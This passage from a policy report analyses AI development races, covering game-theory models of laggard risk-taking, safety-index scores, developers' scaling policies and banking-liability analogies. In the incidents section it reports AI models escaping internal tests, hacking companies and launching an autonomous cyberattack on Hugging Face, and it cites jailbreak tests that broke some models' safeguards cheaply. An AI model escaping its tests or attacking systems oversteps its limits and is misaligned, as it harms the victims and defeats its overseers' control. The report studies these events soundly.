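In the model, each of two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it to win safely. A state at level 1 or 2 can wait or deploy what it has. Deploying the most powerful version it can build carries the full risk of disaster. A state at level 2 can also deploy a level 1 version, which is less likely to win but carries only a partial risk because the state understands it better. An attempt can succeed, cause a disaster, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues.

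Whether the laggard deploys depends mainly on h × e, where e is enmity and h is the chance that deploying a level 1 version ends the race, by victory or by disaster. In the one-step reasoning, a laggard that would otherwise be certain to lose can deploy a level 1 version at the full risk of disaster. This gives it a chance h of escaping defeat, which is worth h × e. It is therefore better off deploying if h × e is greater than the full risk.

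If two states are tied, each expects to win half the time by waiting. Escaping this uncertainty is worth only *he*/2, but at level 2 a state can deploy the weaker version and take only the partial risk. Deploying is therefore worthwhile if *he* is more than twice the partial risk.

Stafford and colleagues prove a version of this result (Proposition 2) for cases where the partial risk is low, the full risk is intermediate, and knowledge advances either slowly or quickly enough. There are three possible outcomes.

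- If he is no more than twice the partial risk, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and there is no risk of disaster.
- If he is somewhat higher, the laggard waits, but both states will deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up. A tie is then more dangerous than a gap.
- If he is above a further threshold, the laggard deploys its immature technology at once. A gap is then more dangerous than a tie, because a laggard that catches up can get the same performance at a lower risk.

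A gap is therefore the more dangerous position only if enmity and the laggard's present ability are both high. A laggard that hates losing still waits if its technology hardly ever works, and one with good technology waits if it doesn't much mind who wins.

In one of their numerical examples, enmity is 0.3, h is 50% and the partial risk is 5%. If the full risk is below about 17%, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage of the race, even when behind. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard can wait instead, but both states still deploy their most powerful version if it catches up. Above 20%, the leader can wait too, and states that are level deploy only the weaker version. The one-step rule puts the laggard's limit at h times enmity, or 15%, which is close to 17%, but the rule ignores how the leader responds.

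Making a technology safer can therefore increase the total danger. If research reduces the full risk from 18% to 16% in this example, the laggard starts deploying a version it would have held back before. Stafford and colleagues find that once both states are deploying everything they can, further improvements reduce the danger. States with greater enmity start deploying at higher levels of risk, so safety research is less likely to increase the danger.

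The laggard can also make the leader more reckless. A leader that expects the laggard to deploy something dangerous may deploy a more powerful version itself, to win before the laggard causes a disaster. These results describe the safest stable behaviour in the model. Where more than one pattern of behaviour is stable, the states could settle on a more dangerous one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when losers can also cause accidents, everyone has less reason to be careful. A state's own precautions then reduce only part of the danger but slow it down just as much. Suppose neither state knows how capable it is, enmity is 0.9, and both contribute equally to the risk. Each then chooses 45% less safety than it would if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless the risk is low enough that both choose to be completely safe.

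### When the follower adds no risk until it catches up

A follower may also be able to advance without adding danger if the leader already has a more powerful system. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or in society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g, which is below 1. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the threshold, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

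While the follower is behind, its capability has no effect on the risk. Catching up increases its profits and takes profits from the leader, so it races at full speed until the firms are level. After that, any advance by either firm moves the frontier and adds risk. The leader may pause and let the follower catch up, particularly if safety research is close behind the frontier. If the frontier is far above the safety threshold, waiting would take too long, so the leader keeps racing.

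Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's capability. When both firms race, they advance faster than the safety threshold by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if they kept pace with safety. If the risk of disaster per unit of time is lower than this difference, racing is worth more than keeping pace, and the firms cannot sustain a slowdown.

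But a firm whose rival races no matter what loses more by slowing down, because it gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth. Between these two values, both racing and pacing are stable. Above the higher value, the leader would slow down even against a rival that always races, so permanent racing is no longer stable when each firm's speed depends only on the firms' current positions. If α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the risk is constant whenever the frontier is above the threshold, the two values are 0.5 and 1.

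In one example, the leader has a small head start and the risk is equivalent to a constant rate of 0.9, between these two values. If both firms expect to race, slowing down until the follower catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader, while racing immediately is worth slightly more, 0.3448, so it races. If the leader could rely on the follower to slow down once they were level, it would advance only as fast as the safety threshold.

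Some leaders of AI companies describe their own position similarly. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. He replied, "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that disaster strikes when new development takes the technology past an unknown threshold. A follower is again harmless while it stays behind the leader, because the leader has already passed through the same levels without disaster. This assumption is reasonable if the danger comes from reaching a new level of capability, but less so if it comes from carelessness, since a follower that skips tests could cause an accident with a system no more powerful than the leader's.

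*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) makes an assumption between these extremes. The follower starts six months behind the leader and creates no risk until its models can automate machine learning engineering. After that, its systems add to the danger, even while the leader's are more advanced. The follower also learns about safety at half the leader's rate.

At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. As the follower catches up, it has fewer of these ideas left to adopt, so it would need 12 months to draw level with a leader that stopped completely. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

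In Gan's model, some rules that slow the leader late in the race reduce its own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the global chance, because the follower catches up when both have very powerful systems. Gan chose the numbers to illustrate a scenario in which development at full speed ends in catastrophe 75% of the time, and did not estimate them from data. Gan also assumes that the follower races, so the model shows how a reckless follower would affect the total risk, but not whether a follower would choose to be reckless.

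### Does it help to know where rivals stand?

A competitor can be wrong about being behind, as several governments were in the arms and space races. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can be more dangerous when everyone knows who is behind. The table uses their formulas for two teams.

| Enmity | Highest possible capability (µ) | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If both know both |
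|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, the race is safest when teams don't know their own capability, because a weak team then can't tell that it is weak and needs to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues think AI researchers were in a similar position in 2013, when they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. That assumption is less plausible for companies that now test their models against their rivals' every few weeks.

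The last two columns are the more useful comparison. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak, whereas if both capabilities are public, the winner is reckless when the teams are close. When capability matters a great deal, two teams are less likely to both be weak than to be close, so secrecy is safer. At lower enmity, making capabilities public can be safer, as in the first row.

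This model assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that publicity is usually safer than secrecy. They describe how far a lead guarantees victory by a number called decisiveness, m. A team with a net lead of k wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−mk))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not enmity. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, a 77% chance if m is 6, and a 98% chance if m is 20.

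When luck matters, giving up a little more safety improves a competitor's chance of winning only slightly, so competitors take fewer risks. Publicity then has two effects. Competitors that learn they are far apart compete less, and those that learn they are close cut safety to win. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, the second effect is stronger only when m is above about 6. Publicity is therefore dangerous mainly near the end of a race, when everyone knows what remains to be done and a small lead is likely to decide the winner.

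Emery-Xu and colleagues use the 1950s missile race to show how secrecy can lead a state to take risks because it thinks it is behind. In 1957, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

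The case only partly fits the theory. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it kept building long after it knew it was ahead. Building more weapons is also different from skipping precautions to get them sooner, and the example gives little evidence that the United States skipped precautions.

These models treat the race as a single choice, so information can't help competitors restrain one another. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, information can help because firms respond to what their rivals do. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product, it can race in secret before its rival reacts. If the safety threshold rises at half the maximum speed, a six-month delay would let the firm build a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can't sustain a slowdown when risk is low, can sustain one at moderate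 risk only if this delay is short enough, and can sustain one at high risk whatever the delay.

Even here, more information does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, each firm fears that its rival might be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is faster, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped first. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in detection can therefore keep both firms from stopping early when they otherwise would have. Stopping early becomes stable again only once detection is faster still.

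### Which assumptions decide the answer?

A competitor's caution is useful only if it makes a disaster less likely. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a race in which caution has no such effect, because both competitors suffer the same disaster with the same probability whoever deploys first. In the one-step rule, δ is then zero, so any improvement in the chance of winning justifies deploying, however large the disaster would be.

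This is an extreme assumption, but a weaker form of it applies whenever a rival is already taking risks. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard with a 12% chance of winning races against a frontrunner that pauses only if the laggard's enmity is above 0.22. If the frontrunner races, that threshold falls to 0.06, because letting the frontrunner win no longer avoids the danger. A competitor may therefore cut safety because its rival does, whether or not it is behind. Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* similarly tended to copy an unsafe opponent.

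The competitors in Tan's model are identical, and so are the laboratories in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). These models can therefore explain why everyone hurries, but not why a laggard might hurry more than a leader.

The result is also sensitive to enmity, which is hard to observe. Suppose a government thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as losing the race, compared with winning it. Its enmity is then 0.1, and it should accept at most a 2.2% risk of disaster to raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If it thinks a disaster would be only twice as bad as losing, its enmity is 0.5 and it should accept up to 20%. Two governments with the same evidence about the technology could therefore make opposite choices if one fears its rival more than the other does.

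Another uncertainty is how much a competitor gains by cutting safety. If skipping tests only doubled the odds of finishing first, instead of multiplying them by 4.5, an evenly matched competitor with an enmity of 0.5 would accept at most a 12.5% risk of disaster, rather than 19%, when only the winner can cause one. Skipping two weeks of tests may hardly affect a race that lasts for years, but it could decide one in which the competitors are days apart.

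A developer that is behind may both catch up on research and release systems without testing them, which these models treat separately. Training a system to match what the leader already has may add little danger, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. Releasing that system untested can cause an accident whether or not the developer has caught up, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues. A laggard can therefore have good reason to speed up its research without having good reason to skip the tests, unless its enmity is high and its product is good enough to win.

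## Are trailing AI developers and states less careful?

If trailing developers gamble, companies should be less careful the lower they rank, except among those too far behind to catch up. To check this, we need a ranking of developers by capability and a separate measure of how careful they are.

Three AI developers led in November 2026. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

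The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* is a broad measure of caution. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on a scale from 4.3 (A+) to 0 (F). The table shows the overall scores and the grades in two of the six areas.

| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
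|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The three leaders have an average score of 2.32, and the other six companies average 0.75. If the scores had nothing to do with capability, the three most capable companies would take the top three places only one time in 84. But all three leaders are American, while four of the other six are Chinese or French. Among the five American companies, Meta and xAI would take the bottom two places by chance one time in ten.

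The scores use evidence up to 3 June 2026, so this comparison also assumes that the same three companies led in the spring. They were already well ahead of the rest on safety in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*, though mostly the same panel graded both editions.

DeepSeek scored lower than both Meta and xAI, even though it should have had less reason to gamble than either. It had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies in April 2026.

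### What does a low grade measure?

A company can score badly because it publishes little, even if it takes no unusual risks. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, and answering is one of the indicators. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have not published a safety framework, the document in which a developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

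The grades for current harms depend less on paperwork, because they draw on safety benchmarks and records of real incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud almost match OpenAI and Google DeepMind on these grades, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral still do much worse.

Attacks on the models' safeguards also had mixed results. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks, but that it broke those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also finds differences among the leaders. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

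A company that no longer expects to catch up might also score badly, because it may save money by employing few safety researchers and writing no framework. This would be careless but not a gamble, since the savings do little to improve its chance of winning.

### Did Meta and xAI rush?

Evidence that a developer rushed would be stronger than a low grade. The Index's reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including missing data on whether its models could do AI research. xAI's framework does not name anyone with the authority to decide what happens when a model crosses a danger threshold. The reviewers also criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok models to make sexual images of real people, including minors. At Meta, they pointed to incidents involving sexual companion chatbots and to a framework that gives the board no power over releases.

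These are serious failures, but they do not show that either company skipped precautions to catch up. The dates when companies publish safety results are slightly better evidence. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card, which describes the safety tests, about six weeks later. But Google had also published a model card late that spring, about three weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. A late report does not prove that the tests were late or rushed.

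Following the same company over time removes some of the effect of differences in size and culture between companies. Between the two editions of the Index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because it published a more detailed framework and ran more tests. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time, did not answer the survey. Both companies were trying to catch up, but by this measure Meta became more careful and xAI became less careful.

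### What developers' own rules say about rivals

Some frameworks allow a developer to relax its safeguards because of what its competitors do. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI writes that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

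This clause may not last, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

Anthropic had committed to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It changed this commitment in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates the measures that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from the stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it has promised to aim for them if it can be confident that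 other relevant developers are doing the same.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says this has not happened yet. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that he saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

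City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* describes a further condition in the February version: Anthropic's promise to pause no longer applies if the company believes it is not in the lead. On that account, the policy makes caution depend directly on rank, as the theory predicts. But the change may be smaller than it looks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the new version points out that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions already warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

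The Index's reviewers also concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own. So the three leaders and at least one trailing developer have all loosened their commitments.

Most of these conditions concern what rivals do, and a developer can use them whether it is ahead or behind. They resemble the way players in the race experiments copied unsafe rivals. But a company with a clause that allows it to relax its safeguards has not necessarily used it.

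### Leaders fail, and leaders wait

Leading developers have had some of the worst known AI accidents. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that an autonomous cyberattack had hit its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped internal tests and hacked companies.

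By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Leaders have more capable models, which can do more damage when they misbehave, and a company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents. The count therefore does not show that OpenAI is more reckless than a company that has published none. To compare companies, we would need to know how many incidents each had for a given amount of use, including those it missed or did not disclose.

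OpenAI also accepted some delay and expense after the attack. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. A trailing developer with less computing power to spare might find that requirement harder to accept.

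Anthropic's decision to wait is a cleaner example because, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Smaller experiments continued.

A leader can accept such a delay more easily than a laggard, but Anthropic's lead was small and recent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on the Artificial Analysis index on 28 October, less than two weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The delay may also have set Anthropic back very little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. And Anthropic already had the highest safety score in both editions of the Index, so its culture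 could explain the decision just as well as its rank. To separate these explanations, we would have to see whether Anthropic still waited when it was in third place.

Governments impose some of the leaders' caution. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. The following month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public only after a preview limited to trusted partners. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) says the US government had requested the limited preview. Officials have more reason to step in when a model has new and dangerous abilities, so a leader may look more careful than a trailing developer partly because the government watches it more closely.

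Support for a general slowdown does not clearly depend on a company's rank either. Fudenberg and Koh note that after Amodei called for slower development in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all voiced support. Musk's company trails the other three. A trailing company might support a slowdown because it fears a disaster, or because it wants a rule that stops the leaders from moving further ahead. Critics suspect instead that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in front. Voicing support commits a company to little, because the leading companies' calls for a pause depend on their rivals stopping too.

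### Copying instead of gambling

Many laggards have a cheaper way to keep up, called distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This gives them some of the benefit of the leader's research without repeating it. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

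People disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese developers catch up. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* quotes an American official saying that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Laggards can also release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download and run. This attracts users and outside developers who might not pay for a second-rate model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's adoption of open weights is closing the gap with the United States.

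Others compete on price. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Companies can also specialise, as Mistral does by building military applications for European governments that want to depend less on foreign suppliers.

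When copying the leader is cheap, a trailing company has less reason to gamble because second place is worth more. Suppose that leading is worth 100 to a company and trailing is worth nothing. Rushing out an untested system would give the company a 20% chance of taking the lead but cost it an expected 15 in damages. The table shows how its choice changes if it can earn 30 by copying the leader.

| What the laggard can earn by copying | Expected gain from rushing, compared with not rushing |
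|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 × 100 − 15 = 5 |
| 30, even if the rushed system fails | 0.2 × 70 − 15 = −1 |
| 30, but nothing if the rushed system fails | 0.2 × 100 − 15 − 30 = −25 |

In the second row, taking the lead is worth only 70 more than copying, so rushing is no longer worthwhile. In the third, the company would also lose its existing business after a failure, for example because customers leave, and rushing becomes a very bad bet. Losing the existing business has the stronger effect. If the damages from rushing were only 10, the laggard in the second row would still gamble, much as the laggard in Liu's model kept gambling when it could not lose the second prize.

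Copying can also make the lead less valuable, because the leader has less time to profit from a new model if rivals can match it within months. But a leader with rivals close behind may feel more pressure to hurry. Copying is also a poor substitute for winning if a company or state believes that the first to build a very powerful AI will dominate everyone else. A developer that only copies the leader will struggle to get ahead of it.

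A company that copies a leader may reproduce the leader's abilities without the safeguards, and once people have downloaded a model's weights, the company cannot take them back. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst in a recent set of safety tests. Laggards could therefore create more danger than leaders even if they chose copying, the commercially safer strategy. This may explain part of the gap in the Index scores, in which case the gap overstates how much laggards gamble.

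### Do China and the United States fit the pattern?

If trailing competitors take more risks, China should accept more risk than the United States, because the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Official statements suggest the opposite. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a US congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build an AI that could match people at most mental tasks. It also quotes President Trump, who declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was leading China. His administration promised to remove regulations that it thought stood in the way of winning.

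Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. This conclusion supports their argument that the United States should avoid provoking such a race, and a Chinese government that was racing might not announce it. But the American statements are hard to explain as the desperation of a country that is behind, because the president who wanted to win also said his country was ahead. They fit better with the fear of losing a lead, which also seems to have driven the Soviet Union to launch Voskhod 1.

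The American government has acted more cautiously than it has spoken. Besides restricting Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, it has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It could be cautious because it leads and has time to spare, or because it is responding to models that can break into computer systems. China has binding national rules on AI, and the Index's reviewers thought Chinese companies' scores mostly reflected those rules. The reviewers still gave the companies low grades for relying on the government instead of making their own safety plans.

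The two countries also discussed AI several times in 2026. In July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, which suggests a strategy of imitation more than desperate bets. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

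The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Each government can therefore claim to favour restraint without accepting a limit that the other could check.

Comparing China and the United States cannot separate the effect of being ahead or behind from the effects of their political systems, companies or access to computer chips. The two countries have not changed places during this contest, so nobody has seen whether China would be more careful if it led or the United States less careful if it trailed.

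## What stops a trailing competitor from gambling?

Whether a trailing competitor gambles depends on how much more it would lose if the gamble failed, whether anyone can make it stop, how bad defeat would be and how far behind it is. Each of these can be changed. Governments have long tried to make bankers bear more of their losses and to close failing banks sooner, so we know more about those remedies than about the ones proposed for AI.

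### Making failure more expensive

If a cap on losses encourages risk-taking, people with more to lose should be more careful. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) tested this in *For Richer, for Poorer*, using bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880. Bank presidents owned many of their banks' shares, which carried double liability. If a bank failed and could not repay its creditors, its shareholders lost their shares and might also have to pay up to the amount the bank had originally raised by selling those shares.

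How much a president could pay depended partly on when he had married. Under the old law, a wife's property became her husband's. From the 1840s, New England states began to let newly married women keep their own property, so the bank's creditors could not take it. Suppose a president had $10,000 of shares in his bank and $4,000 of other property, and his wife had $20,000. If the bank failed, he could owe another $10,000. He would have to pay all of it if he had married before the law changed, but only $4,000 if he had married afterwards.

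Presidents who married after the change ran riskier banks, which borrowed more relative to their capital, took longer to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. These banks also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest for the presidents whose liability had fallen most. States changed their laws at different times and bankers married at different ages, so Koudijs and colleagues could adjust for where a president lived, how old he was and how late he had married.

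The extra caution does not seem to have held back local industry. Among about 1,000 manufacturers, those in counties with more liable bankers were just as likely to adopt steam power, which needed a large investment. The study is good evidence that a cap on losses encourages risk. It is weaker evidence about people who are already desperate, because most of these bankers were not close to failure when they made their choices.

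Studies of the Great Depression disagree about whether double liability made banks safer. *Shareholder liability and bank failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared around 4,200 banks of similar size in neighbouring American states with different rules. Banks with ordinary limited liability got into distress 29% more often than banks whose shareholders had extra liability. A comparison of banks in New York and New Jersey found no evidence that double liability had reduced risk before the Depression, though depositors at double-liability banks were less likely to withdraw their money in a panic.

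Both results could be right. Depositors who know that shareholders will cover some losses have less reason to run, but also less reason to watch the bank. Extra liability may therefore have helped banks survive the Depression by calming depositors as well as by making bankers careful.

### When unlimited liability failed

The City of Glasgow Bank is a warning against relying on liability alone to prevent gambling. All of its 1,819 shareholders had unlimited liability (Goodhart and Postel-Vinay, 2024, *The City of Glasgow Bank failure and the case for liability reform*). Yet from 1873, and especially from 1876, the bank concentrated its lending on borrowers who were in liquidation or close to it. When it failed in October 1878, it had lost £6.2 million, more than six times its capital. Liquidators demanded £2,750 from shareholders for every £100 of shares they held. Depositors got all their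 money back, but only 254 shareholders remained solvent.

Most of the shareholders could not have prevented this, because they saw the accounts once a year and the accounts were false. Seven executive directors did know, and courts sent all of them to prison for knowingly issuing false balance sheets.

Goodhart and Postel-Vinay argue that outside shareholders should keep limited liability, while senior managers should be liable for a fixed multiple of their stake, such as double or triple, and receive higher pay in return. In 1875, 82 British and Irish banks still had unlimited liability and 52 had limited liability. The unlimited banks had no trouble finding shareholders, although critics in the 1870s objected that heavier liability would drive wealthy and capable people away from banking.

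The case does not fit the proposal well, because the seven directors already had unlimited liability and made the bad loans anyway. Sinn's rule that nobody can lose more than they have may explain why. Once closing the bank would have ruined the directors, they had nothing more to lose by keeping it open. Heavy liability can therefore make managers careful while the firm is healthy but give them a reason to gamble, or to hide losses, once it is failing.

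The law can also make a parent company liable for its subsidiaries. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The economists Pat Akey and Ian Appel found that the affected subsidiaries then increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. The subsidiaries did not produce more, so they seem to have spent less on pollution control. This suggests that a rich company would take more care with an AI subsidiary if courts could make it pay for the subsidiary's accidents.

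### Disasters too large to pay for

No parent company could pay for the worst AI accidents. Insurance could add to the money available for damages, and an insurer that charged more for riskier behaviour would give the developer a reason to be careful before any accident happened. The developer in the earlier example had $10 billion in assets and a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Tests that halved the risk would have cost it $300 million and saved it only $100 million.

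Suppose the law requires this developer to buy $20 billion of insurance. If the premium matches the risk, running the tests lowers the premium by $200 million. The tests then save the developer $300 million in total, which just covers their cost. A start-up with $2 billion in assets would still skip the tests.

This works only if the insurer notices whether the developer runs them. Trout reviews cases in which insurers enforced safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research, and others in which they underpriced risk to win business or accepted superficial compliance.

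Trout recommends requiring a few large developers to buy insurance that covers only catastrophes. One specialised insurer would cover them all, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Each developer would then help pay for its rivals' accidents, which would give it a reason to check on those rivals. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns and uses. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would gain if more developers had to buy cover, although it did not fund the research.

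The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed another approach, in which courts award extra damages for smaller accidents when the same conduct risked a disaster too large to compensate. Suppose the $100 billion disaster has a probability of 2% and a smaller accident has a probability of 20%. If the smaller accident would cost the developer $10 billion in extra damages, its expected payment is $2 billion, the same as the expected harm from the disaster. If the tests also halved the risk of a smaller accident, they would save the developer $1 billion on average, so it would run them.

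A developer that pays out all $10 billion of its assets has nothing left to lose, which gives it a strong reason to gamble. It would also want to hide any accident that could serve as a warning, if it could, and some disasters may come without a warning.

In Tan's model, both rivals suffer the same disaster whoever causes it, so the prospect of disaster deters neither of them. Liability fixes this problem because a court could make only the responsible rival pay. No court could collect after a disaster that nobody survives, so the payment would have to come earlier, through insurance premiums or damages for near misses.

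### Closing the bank before its capital is gone

Regulators can also prevent a failing firm from gambling again. In 1991, after the thrift crisis, Congress introduced prompt corrective action, a rule that requires regulators to restrict and then close failing American banks while they still have some capital. It was meant to stop regulators from leaving insolvent banks open.

A bank whose capital falls below 4% of its assets must submit a plan to restore it. It must also limit its growth, and it cannot pay dividends that would leave it short of capital. Below 3%, regulators normally have to go further, for example by making it sell shares, accept a merger or replace its managers. They can also limit the interest it pays on deposits, which would have stopped the zombie thrifts from attracting money with high rates. If capital falls to 2% or less, regulators generally have 90 days to take control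 of the bank or justify another course. (Banks must also meet capital requirements that depend on how risky their assets are.)

In the earlier example of a firm with debts of 100, a bad bet attracted any owner whose assets were between 60 and 110. Under this rule, regulators would restrict the owner once assets fell to about 104 and take over the firm at about 102. That removes most of the range where the bet is attractive, but an owner with assets of 105 would still want to bet.

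The prompt corrective action rule made distressed banks rebuild their capital faster, but the effect lasted only a few years. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, found that the rule had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund in the financial crisis. Reported capital often falls only after a bank is in serious trouble. Silicon Valley Bank reported enough capital to avoid any restrictions shortly before it failed.

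A fixed threshold also gives a bank near it a reason to hide losses, as some Japanese banks did in the 1990s. And a regulator that closes banks early will sometimes close one that would have recovered.

### What would an equivalent for AI developers need?

A similar rule for AI developers would need a warning sign that appears before an accident and can be checked by outsiders. Falling behind in the rankings would be a poor sign, because some trailing developers are careful and restricting them would protect the leader. A shortage of cash is more useful. For example, a developer with only a few months of funding left might need an outside auditor's approval for each release. But publishing such a threshold could scare investors away from a developer close to it and cause the shortage it was meant to detect.

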